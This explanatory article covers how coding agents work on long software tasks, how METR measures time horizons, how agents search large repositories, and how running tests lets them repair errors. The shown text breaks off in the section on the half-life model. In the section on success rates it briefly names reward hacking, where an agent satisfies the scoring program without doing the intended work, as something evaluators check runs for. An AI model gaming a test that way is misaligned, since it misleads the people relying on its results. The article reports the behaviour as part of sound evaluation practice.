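# Coding agents on long tasks: how searching a repository and iterating on tests extend what AI can finish, and what limits their reliability

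## What a coding agent is and how task length is measured

A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads, changes and runs code until a task appears finished. Programmers use agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to fix bugs, add features and write tests, describing each task in ordinary prose. Early code-writing models produced a few lines at a time, but agents now attempt work that would take a person hours or days, so researchers have needed a way to measure how long a task an agent can complete. The most widely cited measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research non-profit.

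The model inside an agent is a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. It works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model only produces text, so it relies on the software around it to open files and run programs. This software is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. If the model's output includes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder", the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex repeats this cycle until the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

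One pass through the loop is a step, and the whole attempt from instruction to final message is a run. Anthropic's developer documentation calls a single pass a "turn", while Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the reply.

Codex sends the earlier messages, tool calls and results with every new query, so the prompt grows during a run. The model's context window limits how long the prompt can get. This window is the maximum number of tokens, both received and produced, that the model can take into account at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it before finishing the task. To free up space, the harness usually replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, which is called compaction.

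Because so much depends on the harness, a score measures the model and harness together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, complains that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems. METR saw a mild effect of the harness when it moved its tests to a new software platform. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its measurements, compared five models on both platforms using the same tasks. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old platform, apparently because its scaffold suited them better.

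### A short run on a small bug

A repository is the collection of files that makes up a software project, usually with a record of past changes. A test suite is a set of small programs that call parts of the project's code and compare the results with the right answers.

Suppose a billing program has a repository of a few hundred files, and a customer reports that it crashes when it calculates the next payment date for a December invoice. The agent might have the six tools that *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) lists: list a folder, search for a pattern, read a range of lines, replace a passage, run the tests, and submit.

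The run begins with the report in the prompt. The model first searches for "next payment", and the harness returns four matches: the function's definition and three uses in other files. The next tool call opens the definition. The function adds one to the month and changes nothing else, so in December it produces month thirteen. The model then calls the edit tool to make the function turn month thirteen into month one. In this set of tools, an edit must quote the text it replaces, and that text must appear in exactly one place, which makes it harder to change the wrong line.

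Then the agent runs the tests. Forty-one pass and one fails. The log shows that the function should have returned 15 January 2027 but returned 15 January 2026. The edit had corrected the month but not the year. The log is added to the prompt, and the model outputs a second edit that also adds one to the year. All forty-two tests now pass, and the agent submits the change with a short message explaining the cause and the repair.

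*SWE-agent* (2024), an early paper on designing tools for such agents, calls the first part of this work localization (finding the files and lines that cause the problem) and the second part editing. Anthropic describes Claude Code's loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says these phases blend together. They barely do in a run this small, but a request to restructure a login module and update its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

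A model that writes code once and never executes it would have submitted the first edit. The code would have looked reasonable and stopped the crash, but it would have given every December customer a payment date eleven months in the past. To write the second edit, the same model needed only one line of evidence about what the code did, which it could get by running it. Some harnesses require this step. When a test runner is available, the harness in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* blocks submission until the agent has run the tests on its latest edits.

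The example also depended on someone having written a test that checked the year. Without it, the agent would have seen every test pass after the first edit and stopped. The other forty-one tests were there to catch regressions, which are new faults in something that worked before.

Researchers who score agents therefore often hide some tests from them. An agent may run the visible tests as it works, but researchers use the hidden ones to judge whether it succeeded. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, draws on 2,294 changes that programmers made to twelve Python projects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that each item pairs a description of the problem with a hidden test suite that passes only once the right change is in place.

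### Timing people to measure tasks

METR measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. Counting steps or tokens would give a different length for every agent, and lines of code are no better, since a one-line repair can take a day to find. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

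*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and the January 2026 revision raised the number to 228. The shortest task, a question about which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert one data format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics processors. A program scores every task.

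To measure human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to make timed attempts at the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The 2025 paper used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, where an ordinary average would give two and a half. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would change the average time by about 25%.

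METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates task length. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded. METR's reason is that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But a failure after six hours is also some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, and counting it that way would increase the estimated task lengths.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable measurement of how long a person takes and rely on an expert's estimate instead. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Even the measured times are rough. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80%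 of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, so these errors tend to make the strongest models look more capable than they are.

### From success rates to a horizon

Each agent attempts the same tasks several times, because it can succeed on one run and fail on the next. METR currently uses six runs per task. Its staff then check suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended work. Each run counts as either a success or a failure.

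If one plots an agent's success rate against human time, it generally falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. For a task that takes people time $t$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, $h$, is the 50% time horizon, the task length $t$ at which the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The second, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the exponent as going from eight to sixteen. Closely similar tasks get less weight, so that a large group of them does not dominate the fit.

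Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any reliability $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ = 120 minutes and a slope of $\beta = 1$ has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Its predicted success rate is one in three on a four-hour task and one in five on an eight-hour task. With a shallower slope of $\beta = 0.8$, the 50% horizon stays at two hours but the 80% horizon shrinks to about 21 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.77 and 1.

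Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. Because the curve has only two adjustable parameters, it can fit those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR showed this by altering the data for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

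Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In their reanalysis, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

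For these reasons, a single horizon is a loose estimate. METR's margins of error have typically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models that succeed at most of the available tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its task suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

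An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that included its horizon at the time, the agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer also needs more than a 50% horizon to decide which jobs to automate, since some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon with the tasks it has. It estimates that this would take around 300 very different tasks in each length range, with hardly any faulty ones.

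### Three common misreadings

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work on its own. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than humans, partly because they look up less and often write working code at the first attempt. An agent may also run all night on a task that a programmer would finish in a morning.

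METR times experts who know their field but have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. Someone who maintains the code may need far less. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of real changes from METR's own repositories, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. At that ratio, a two-hour task for a newcomer would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The ratio may well differ in other projects, but it is hard to doubt that maintainers are faster. The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and agents did worse on the messier ones even after the researchers accounted for length.

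METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though they would take one person a thousand hours. A thousand people could solve them within an hour, because no solver would need to know what the others had found. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that a person can understand only if they remember what they have already tried.

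## Finding the right code in a large repository

In the billing example, one search found the faulty function among a few hundred files. Large systems are much harder to search. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software averaging 2.4 million lines of code. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is 24 million tokens, so a model with a one-million-token context window could read about 4% of the code at a time.

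A larger context window would help less than one might expect. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's accuracy falls as unrelated material builds up in its window, an effect programmers call context rot. Training the model on the repository is a poor substitute for having it read the code, because the code keeps changing and models recall details from training less reliably than they read them from the prompt.

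An agent has to read selectively in a large repository. The harness resends earlier results with each query, so a 5,000-token search result at the start of a hundred-step run adds about half a million input tokens over the run, unless compaction removes it. Model providers usually charge less for repeated input, but it still takes up room in the context window.

*Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) credits *SWE-agent* (2024) with introducing the idea of an agent-computer interface. Just as software for people has menus and windows that suit them, a tool for a model should return text the model can use, in amounts that fit its context window. Researchers are still working on how to design such tools. According to *RepoNav* (2026), search tools usually return code snippets in a flat list, while command-line tools leave the agent to work out the repository's structure from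 raw output.

### Text search and directory listings

The simplest tool is text search, usually with the program grep or a faster successor. The agent supplies a pattern, and grep returns every line that contains it, with the file name and line number. The results might take up a hundred tokens for a rare function name and tens of thousands for "date". Text search needs no preparation and always works on the current files, including the agent's own edits.

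Text search is limited because it matches characters rather than meaning. If the programmer had named the billing function "advance_cycle" and never written "next payment", the agent's first search would have returned nothing. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) describes how a model using grep has to guess the terms a project uses, check the results and refine the guess.

Familiarity with the project makes those guesses easier. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested this by altering how repositories looked without changing what the code did. Success on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, fell by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the model. Agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra ones went into exploring the repository and locating code. Scores on famous open-source projects therefore probably overstate how easily an agent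 would find its way around a company's private code.

A directory listing shows file and folder names, which help when they are descriptive, but not what the files contain. The repositories in *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) have 759 files on average, excluding tests, and the largest has 7,649. If each file's name and folder take ten tokens, a full listing would use about 8,000 tokens for the average repository and 76,000 for the largest. An agent can avoid most of that by opening one folder at a time, but it may never open the right one.

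### Following definitions and references

Once the agent has found one relevant function, it can use other tools to find related code. One kind of tool takes a name and returns the place where the code defines it, and another returns the places that use it. In the billing program, the second tool would lead the agent from the date function to the code that prints invoices and the code that sends reminders, either of which might depend on the old behavior.

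These tools usually rely on a parser, a program that breaks source code into its functions, classes and statements. An agent can do much of the same work with grep. But a common name such as "update" may belong to dozens of unrelated functions, which a parser can often distinguish.

Each lookup returns little text, but many lookups add up. In *SWE-Adept* (2026), an agent that searches mostly by following code dependencies solved 37.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, while SWE-agent solved 30.3% with the same model, GPT-5.2. The new agent used about two and a half times as many tokens as SWE-agent. It could also try several repairs and undo the bad ones, so better navigation explains only part of the gain, perhaps a small part.

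Following connections works only from a good starting point. It also fails when a connection does not appear in the code, as when a program reads the name of the function to call from a settings file.

### Building an index in advance

An index is a record of the repository that software prepares before the agent starts searching. The most common kind uses embeddings. A program cuts the files into chunks, and a neural network converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. The same network converts the agent's query, and the tool returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "when is the customer charged again" could find "advance_cycle" even though the two share no words.

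Each search of an index of code chunks returns a few short passages, so it uses few tokens, but someone has to build the index and update it when files change. Splitting files into chunks can also separate a function from its class. In a large repository many chunks resemble each other, and approximate matching is a poor way to find an exact name.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the lead embeddings have tended to show over text search in published comparisons came from how researchers set up the tests. For text search, the study used BM25, a standard formula that ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Each method was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right files came nearer the top of the first ten results. On carefully written bug reports, embeddings led by 0.12 when both methods searched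 small chunks of code. BM25 works better on whole files, and when it searched those instead, the lead shrank to 0.03, which could be chance. On programmers' descriptions of their changes, embeddings kept a lead of 0.06 to 0.13.

A bug in pandas, a Python library for handling tables of data, shows how much the wording of a bug description affects search. When one description said that "DataFrame.reset_index" did not accept a certain kind of input, text search ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. The programmer's original title began with "DOC" and mentioned the docs, so text search ranked documentation files higher and the right file eighth, while embedding search ranked the right file first.

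Xue and colleagues also had a language model add likely function names and error messages to each query before the search. Text search then scored at least as well as embeddings on all four sets of Python queries. A coding agent does something similar when it writes its own search terms, which may explain why grep is good enough for agents. Combining the text-search and embedding rankings still beat using either alone, and none of their roughly 30 methods for choosing the better ranking for each query reliably improved on the combination.

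They then gave an agent different search tools on 96 tasks and counted how often it edited exactly the right files. The choice of tool changed that rate by only about 4 percentage points. In a smaller test on 30 tasks, with three models in four setups, the rate ranged from 3% to 30%.

Bhola and colleagues found a larger effect from an index that combines embeddings, text search and a code graph (a map of which functions call which). They ran Claude Opus 4.7 in the same harness, SuperCoder, with and without the index. Over 91 tasks with three runs each, the agent solved 50.4% with the index and 41.9% without it. At least one of the first five files it turned to needed changing in 85% of runs with the index, up from 44% without it. The index also reduced the average run from 36 steps to 28. The cost per run hardly changed, but the cost figures count only calls to the model, so they appear to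 exclude the cost of building the index.

Comparing SuperCoder with and without the index overstates the index's benefit, because SuperCoder was unusually bad at finding files without it. OpenCode, a harness that uses only text search, found a correct file early in 75% of runs with the same model and solved 45.3% of the tasks. SuperCoder with the index did better than OpenCode, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

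Bhola and colleagues suggest that an index is most useful for changes that span several files, because it improved file-finding most on those tasks. But their file-finding measure gave the agent credit for finding just one of the files. The index raised the success rate by about 6 points on tasks that changed three or more files, compared with 11 on single-file tasks. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but the results give little reason to think that finding one file helps an agent much when it needs them all.

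### Handing the search to a second agent

An agent can also delegate its search to another agent, usually called a subagent, which has its own context window. The subagent runs the searches, reads the results and returns a short report. In *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026), for example, the report lists the suspect files and functions and the chains of calls around them. The main agent receives perhaps one page instead of fifty pages of search results, which uses less of its context window. The total cost may still rise, because the subagent's tokens are also billed.

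The subagent may leave out something the main agent needs. Jarmak points out the same risk in any search that narrows down the code in stages, because a file dropped at the first stage is unavailable to later ones.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared an agent that delegates search to a second agent with a single agent that searches using embeddings, on 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. The single agent answered 65% correctly. The delegating agent answered 46% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. Of its failures, 42% arose in the hand-off between the two agents. Most of these showed no sign of a problem, and the final answer was confident and well written but wrong.

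That result is a serious warning about summaries but weak evidence against delegation as a whole, because the two designs also used different search tools and the experiment cannot separate the effects. The single agent's lead ranged from 6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 50 with Gemini 3 Flash, and all four models were well behind the best of 2026. The agents also only answered questions, whereas an agent that edits code can discover from a failing test that a report was incomplete.

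*Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (2026) found that smaller models can explore a repository at lower cost, with some loss of accuracy. The strongest model found the right files most often but also used the most time and tokens.

### Testing search without editing

An agent's final score doesn't show whether it failed to find the right code or found it and wrote a bad change. SWE-Explore therefore tests search alone. Zhang and colleagues took 848 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 203 repositories and asked each system to name the five most relevant passages of code. They built the answer key for each issue from at least two runs in which strong agents had solved it, and counted code as needed if every run had read it. A language model chose some additions to the key, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The answer key for an issue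 averaged 1,578 lines from 4.3 files, although the repair changed only 1.4 files on average.

Five general coding agents running GPT-5.4, including Claude Code and Codex, found between 64% and 68% of the needed files. A single search found 8% with BM25 and 9% with a simple embedding model. Searching again after seeing the first results evidently helps a great deal, but the answer key also favors agents because it was based on the files agents read. The result is consistent with that of Xue and colleagues, who asked only for the files to edit and used much stronger embedding models.

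Within those files, the agents picked out only 14% to 19% of the needed lines. Zhang and colleagues call this the main bottleneck, but their follow-up makes it look less severe. They had a fixed agent attempt 150 of the repairs using only the passages each system had chosen, with the rest of the repository hidden. The agent solved 59.7% when given all the needed lines and 50.3% when given Codex's passages. Many of the lines that successful agents had read were evidently not essential. CoSIL, a system that searches a code graph, covered 79% of the needed lines, and the agent solved 59.3% with its passages.

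Zhang and colleagues also removed some of the code passages needed for each repair to see how many the repairing agent could do without. On the easier issues, its success rate stayed low when it had up to half of the passages, then jumped somewhere between half and three quarters. A repair often depends on several pieces of code at once, so the first few are of little use without the rest. Once the agent had three quarters of the passages, replacing the missing ones with random code did little harm. For a short task, it is therefore safer to read too much than too little. This may not hold for long runs, in which far more irrelevant text can accumulate.

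### LoLBench and the limits of search on large systems

SWE-Explore's repositories average 180,000 lines. The systems in LoLBench, which Peng and colleagues released in September 2026, are about 13 times larger. They include Kubernetes, which manages software across many computers, and the Java development kit OpenJDK. LoLBench has 100 tasks from 29 systems in eight programming languages.

Each LoLBench task starts from a proposal of about 5,000 words, in which a project's developers described a new feature and its general design before anyone had built it. One proposal called for replacing Python's parser. Whoever makes this change has to find which other parts of Python depend on the old parser, because the proposal does not list them all. On average, the proposals name only 7% of the classes (units that group related data and functions) that the developers eventually changed.

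The changes are also much bigger than in earlier benchmarks. The developers' solutions averaged about 5,500 changed lines across 65 files, compared with 38 lines in two or three files for SWE-bench Verified. An agent does not have to copy the developers' design, because Peng and colleagues judge its work with hidden tests that use the software from the outside. They also check for regressions with tests that passed before the change.

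The evaluation covered 28 agents, formed by combining six models with five harnesses and leaving out two unavailable pairings. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with a six-hour limit and no internet access. The two best agents each resolved 14% of the tasks. Both used Claude Opus 5, one in Claude Code and the other in mini-SWE-agent, which took about three times as long. The median agent resolved 2%.

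Opus 5 in Claude Code often finished part of a task. It passed 53% of the tests for new behavior and completed 26% of the proposal sections that called for code. A person might find such partial work useful, but the benchmark counts a task as resolved only if everything passes.

While writing their first solutions, the agents spent 60% of their steps locating code. Depending on the agent, they opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed. Apart from one agent that often ran out of time, they edited between 37% and 65% of those files. Most of the files they opened were ones the developers had not changed, though some of that reading was surely necessary to understand the system.

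Peng and colleagues then examined why the agents failed. They used fixed rules to find signs of problems in each run's record, such as a relevant file that the agent never opened or an edit that it never tested. They also had a language model judge whether the agent had misunderstood the proposal or planned badly, without giving the model the outcome. When a failed task showed several problems, the researchers divided the blame among them. Locating code accounted for about a third of the blame, the largest share, and editing accounted for 27%. The rest went to problems such as poor planning and inadequate testing.

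In nearly all the failures blamed on locating code, the agent reached some of the right files and missed others. That fits SWE-Explore's finding that a repair needs several pieces of code together. But the rules used to classify failures may exaggerate the role of search. When a solution involves 65 files, almost any unfinished attempt will have missed some of them, including one by an agent that decided the job was too big and built only part of it. Better search tools would not solve that agent's planning problem.

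Peng and colleagues then tested how much the missing information mattered. They gave three of the agents the proposals with two additions from the developers' solution: a file tree showing where the code belonged, and a specification of the interfaces, meaning the functions and classes that other code would use.

| Agent | Tasks resolved, proposal only | Tasks resolved, with additions | New-behavior tests passed, proposal only | New-behavior tests passed, with additions |
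|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% | 28.6% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% | 18.3% | 31.6% |

The gains of 16 to 22 percentage points came without any change to the models or harnesses. Once the agents knew where the required code should go and what form it should take, they could evidently write much more of it than their first scores suggested. With the additions, even DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had resolved only one task before, did better than Opus 5 had with the proposals alone.

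It is unclear how much of this is due to search, because the agents received the file tree and the interface specification together. A file tree mostly shows where code is. An interface specification also includes design decisions, such as a new function's name and inputs, that agents could not have found by searching the old code. Giving some agents only the file tree would have separated the two effects.

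The length of the runs also doesn't show whether the additions mainly spared the agents some searching. Opus 5 averaged 168 steps with the additions and 166 without them, at almost the same cost, and DeepSeek V4 Flash took 55 more steps with them. Less searching might be expected to shorten the runs, but the agents may have spent the effort they saved on writing more of the feature.

Even with the file tree and the interfaces in its prompt, Opus 5 failed 66 of the 100 tasks. Some of those failures may still involve search, since a list of files does not identify every relevant line in them. In others, the agent may have had all the code it needed and still made the wrong change.

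## How running tests corrects errors and lengthens tasks

Even an agent that has found all the right code sometimes changes it wrongly. In the billing example, the agent's first edit got the year wrong, and only a failing test revealed the mistake. An agent can repair its errors this way many times in a run. Simple arithmetic can estimate how much this lengthens the tasks an agent can finish, and measurements of real agents show where the estimate is wrong.

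### The repair loop

A careful repair begins with reproducing the fault, or making it happen on demand. If the billing program had no test for December, the agent could write one that checks that the payment after 15 December 2026 falls on 15 January 2027. It should run this test before editing anything. If the test fails, the agent has probably triggered the customer's bug, and if the same test passes after the edit, the edit is probably why. A test that the agent writes after the edit is weaker evidence, since it might have passed on the old code too. It also helps to run the existing test suite before editing, because some projects have tests that already fail, and an agent with no record of them may waste steps on faults it did not cause.

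After the edit, the quickest feedback often comes from a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program in languages such as Java and Rust. The compiler rejects a missing bracket, a misspelled function name or a piece of text where a number belongs, and reports the file and line. Python doesn't have this check, so a misspelled name may cause an error only when the program reaches that line, although separate checking tools find many of these mistakes earlier. A compiler would not catch a payment date in the wrong year, because 2026 is as valid a number as 2027.

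Tests can expose wrong results because they execute the code. The log of a failed test usually gives the expected value and the actual one. After a crash, it also contains a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress at the time. In the billing program, the trace might show that the invoice printer called the payment function, which called the date library, which raised an error on month thirteen. The agent can then work back from the crash to the cause. The cause may be far from the crash, since a wrong date may cause no error until a function in another file uses it. The agent may have to print intermediate values to find where they first go wrong.

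Once the new test passes, the agent runs the rest of the suite to look for regressions. Suppose the repair renamed one of the payment function's inputs. The code that sends reminders still uses the old name, so its test fails and the agent must make another edit. The agent should stop when all the tests pass and it has dealt with everything in the request, but it may run out of time or tokens first.

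Passing tests show only that the code gave the right answers for the inputs tested. If the agent has misread the request, a test it wrote will probably contain the same misreading.

Agents seem to do the checking itself fairly well. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model sorted 6,967 mistakes from agents' runs by type. Only 2.6% were mistakes in verification, such as never reproducing the bug or ignoring a failing test.

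### Agentless and the case against a free loop

In 2024 it was unclear whether agents needed to choose their own steps. Agentless, a system that Xia and colleagues released that year, followed a fixed sequence in which the model located the suspect code and wrote a repair, and the system then validated the result. The model did not decide whether to search again or run another command. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) list its score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, as 32.0%. Two more elaborate systems from the same year scored lower, MASAI at 28.3% and AutoCodeRover at 19%.

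These scores show that a fixed pipeline could compete with early agents, and that much of those agents' apparent skill did not depend on a loop in which they chose their own actions. They do not show that the pipeline was better, because they come from different models, prompts and budgets. Agentless still validated its repairs, so its results challenge the need for open-ended iteration but not the use of feedback.

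Later scores are much higher. Rahman and colleagues report that in 2026 three agents each solved between 75% and 77% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. The models had also improved greatly in those two years, so we can't tell from the rise how much the loop contributed. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to run the same model with the same budget in a fixed pipeline and in a free loop, on both short and long tasks. The length of the tasks should matter a great deal.

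### How repairing errors lengthens tasks

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a fraction $e$ of its steps, and that any error it leaves in place ruins the task. It completes $n$ steps without error with probability

$$P(n) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time, since $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. It completes a 69-step task about half the time.

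Now suppose the agent runs tests as it works and repairs a share $c$ of its errors. Only the remainder can ruin the task, so the effective error rate is $e(1-c)$:

$$P(n) = \bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_{50\%} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\bigl(1-e(1-c)\bigr)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e(1-c)}$$

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. Success on the 200-step task rises to 67%, and the length at which the agent succeeds half the time grows to about 346 steps. Repairing a fraction $c$ of errors multiplies that length by roughly $1/(1-c)$, which is five in this case.

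| Share of errors repaired | Success on 20 steps | Success on 200 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 50% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | 138 |
| 80% | 96% | 67% | 14% | 346 |
| 90% | 98% | 82% | 37% | 693 |
| 95% | 99% | 90% | 61% | 1,386 |

On a 20-step task, repairing 80% of errors raises success by only 14 percentage points. This may help explain why Agentless could compete on SWE-bench Lite, where the bug fixes are small. On short tasks, a system can also make up for errors by producing several complete attempts and choosing one that passes the tests. With the same 1% error rate and no repairs, five independent attempts at the 200-step task give a 51% chance that at least one is right. At 1,000 steps, a 50% chance would take about 16,000 attempts and a perfect way of recognizing the successful one, so on long tasks an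 agent has to repair errors within the run.

Each percentage point added to $c$ lengthens the tasks an agent can finish by more than the previous one did. Raising $c$ from 80% to 90% doubles the length of task the agent can finish half the time, and raising it from 90% to 95% doubles that length again. But the agent can repair only the errors it detects. If tests expose 80% of errors and nothing else reveals the rest, $c$ cannot exceed 0.8, and even an agent that repaired every error it detected could finish tasks of at most 346 steps half the time. To finish longer tasks as often, the agent would need better tests or a lower initial error rate.

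This calculation leaves out the steps that repairs take and the new errors they can introduce. At a 1% error rate, a 346-step task contains three or four errors, so repairs of ten steps each add little work. New errors matter more. If one repair in ten introduces an error, which the agent has the usual 80% chance of repairing, the gain falls from a factor of five to about 4.6. If three in ten do, it falls to 3.8.

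The calculation also ignores when the agent discovers an error. A compiler message arrives before other code depends on the faulty line, but a test at the end of the run may reveal a bad design choice after the agent has built fifty files on it. The agent may then have too little time or room in its context window to start again. On the other hand, not every remaining error makes the task fail, since a clumsy function may still pass every test.

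The most doubtful assumption is that each step is equally likely to be wrong, whatever happened before. Rahman and colleagues had people label the steps in agents' runs as correct or incorrect. On software engineering tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. One mistaken belief about the code can produce a series of bad edits, so an early correction may prevent several later errors.

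### Errors that breed more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with the same arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects itself, the task length at which it succeeds with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.5% doubles the task length, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only half a percentage point. The "illusion" in the title is that progress is slowing, when small gains per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

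They then tested whether $p$ stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each round, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the model received no feedback on its answers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first round. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 rounds when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

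Accuracy in individual rounds fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier answers to separate two possible causes, the length of the prompt and the models' earlier errors. With an entirely correct record, accuracy in round 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the prompt. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong answers into the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun. The largest models coped well with a long, correct record, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

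Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, models received all the words at once. GPT-5 returned the correct total at least 80% of the time for up to 2,176 words, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for up to 432. If the error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Both models would score above 99.9% on a test of single steps, which would hardly distinguish them.

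Most strong coding agents now reason before they act, so they may be less prone to self-conditioning than the weaker models in this experiment. But their errors also remain in the repository. Even an agent that ignores its earlier mistakes has to work with a function it broke forty steps ago, unless a failing test prompts it to fix the function. Removing earlier answers from the prompt reduced self-conditioning in the running-total task, but a coding agent still has to find the bad edit and undo it.

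### The half-life model and the 80% horizon

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, this chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives radioactive atoms their half-life, and it would give an agent one too. If $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

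$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

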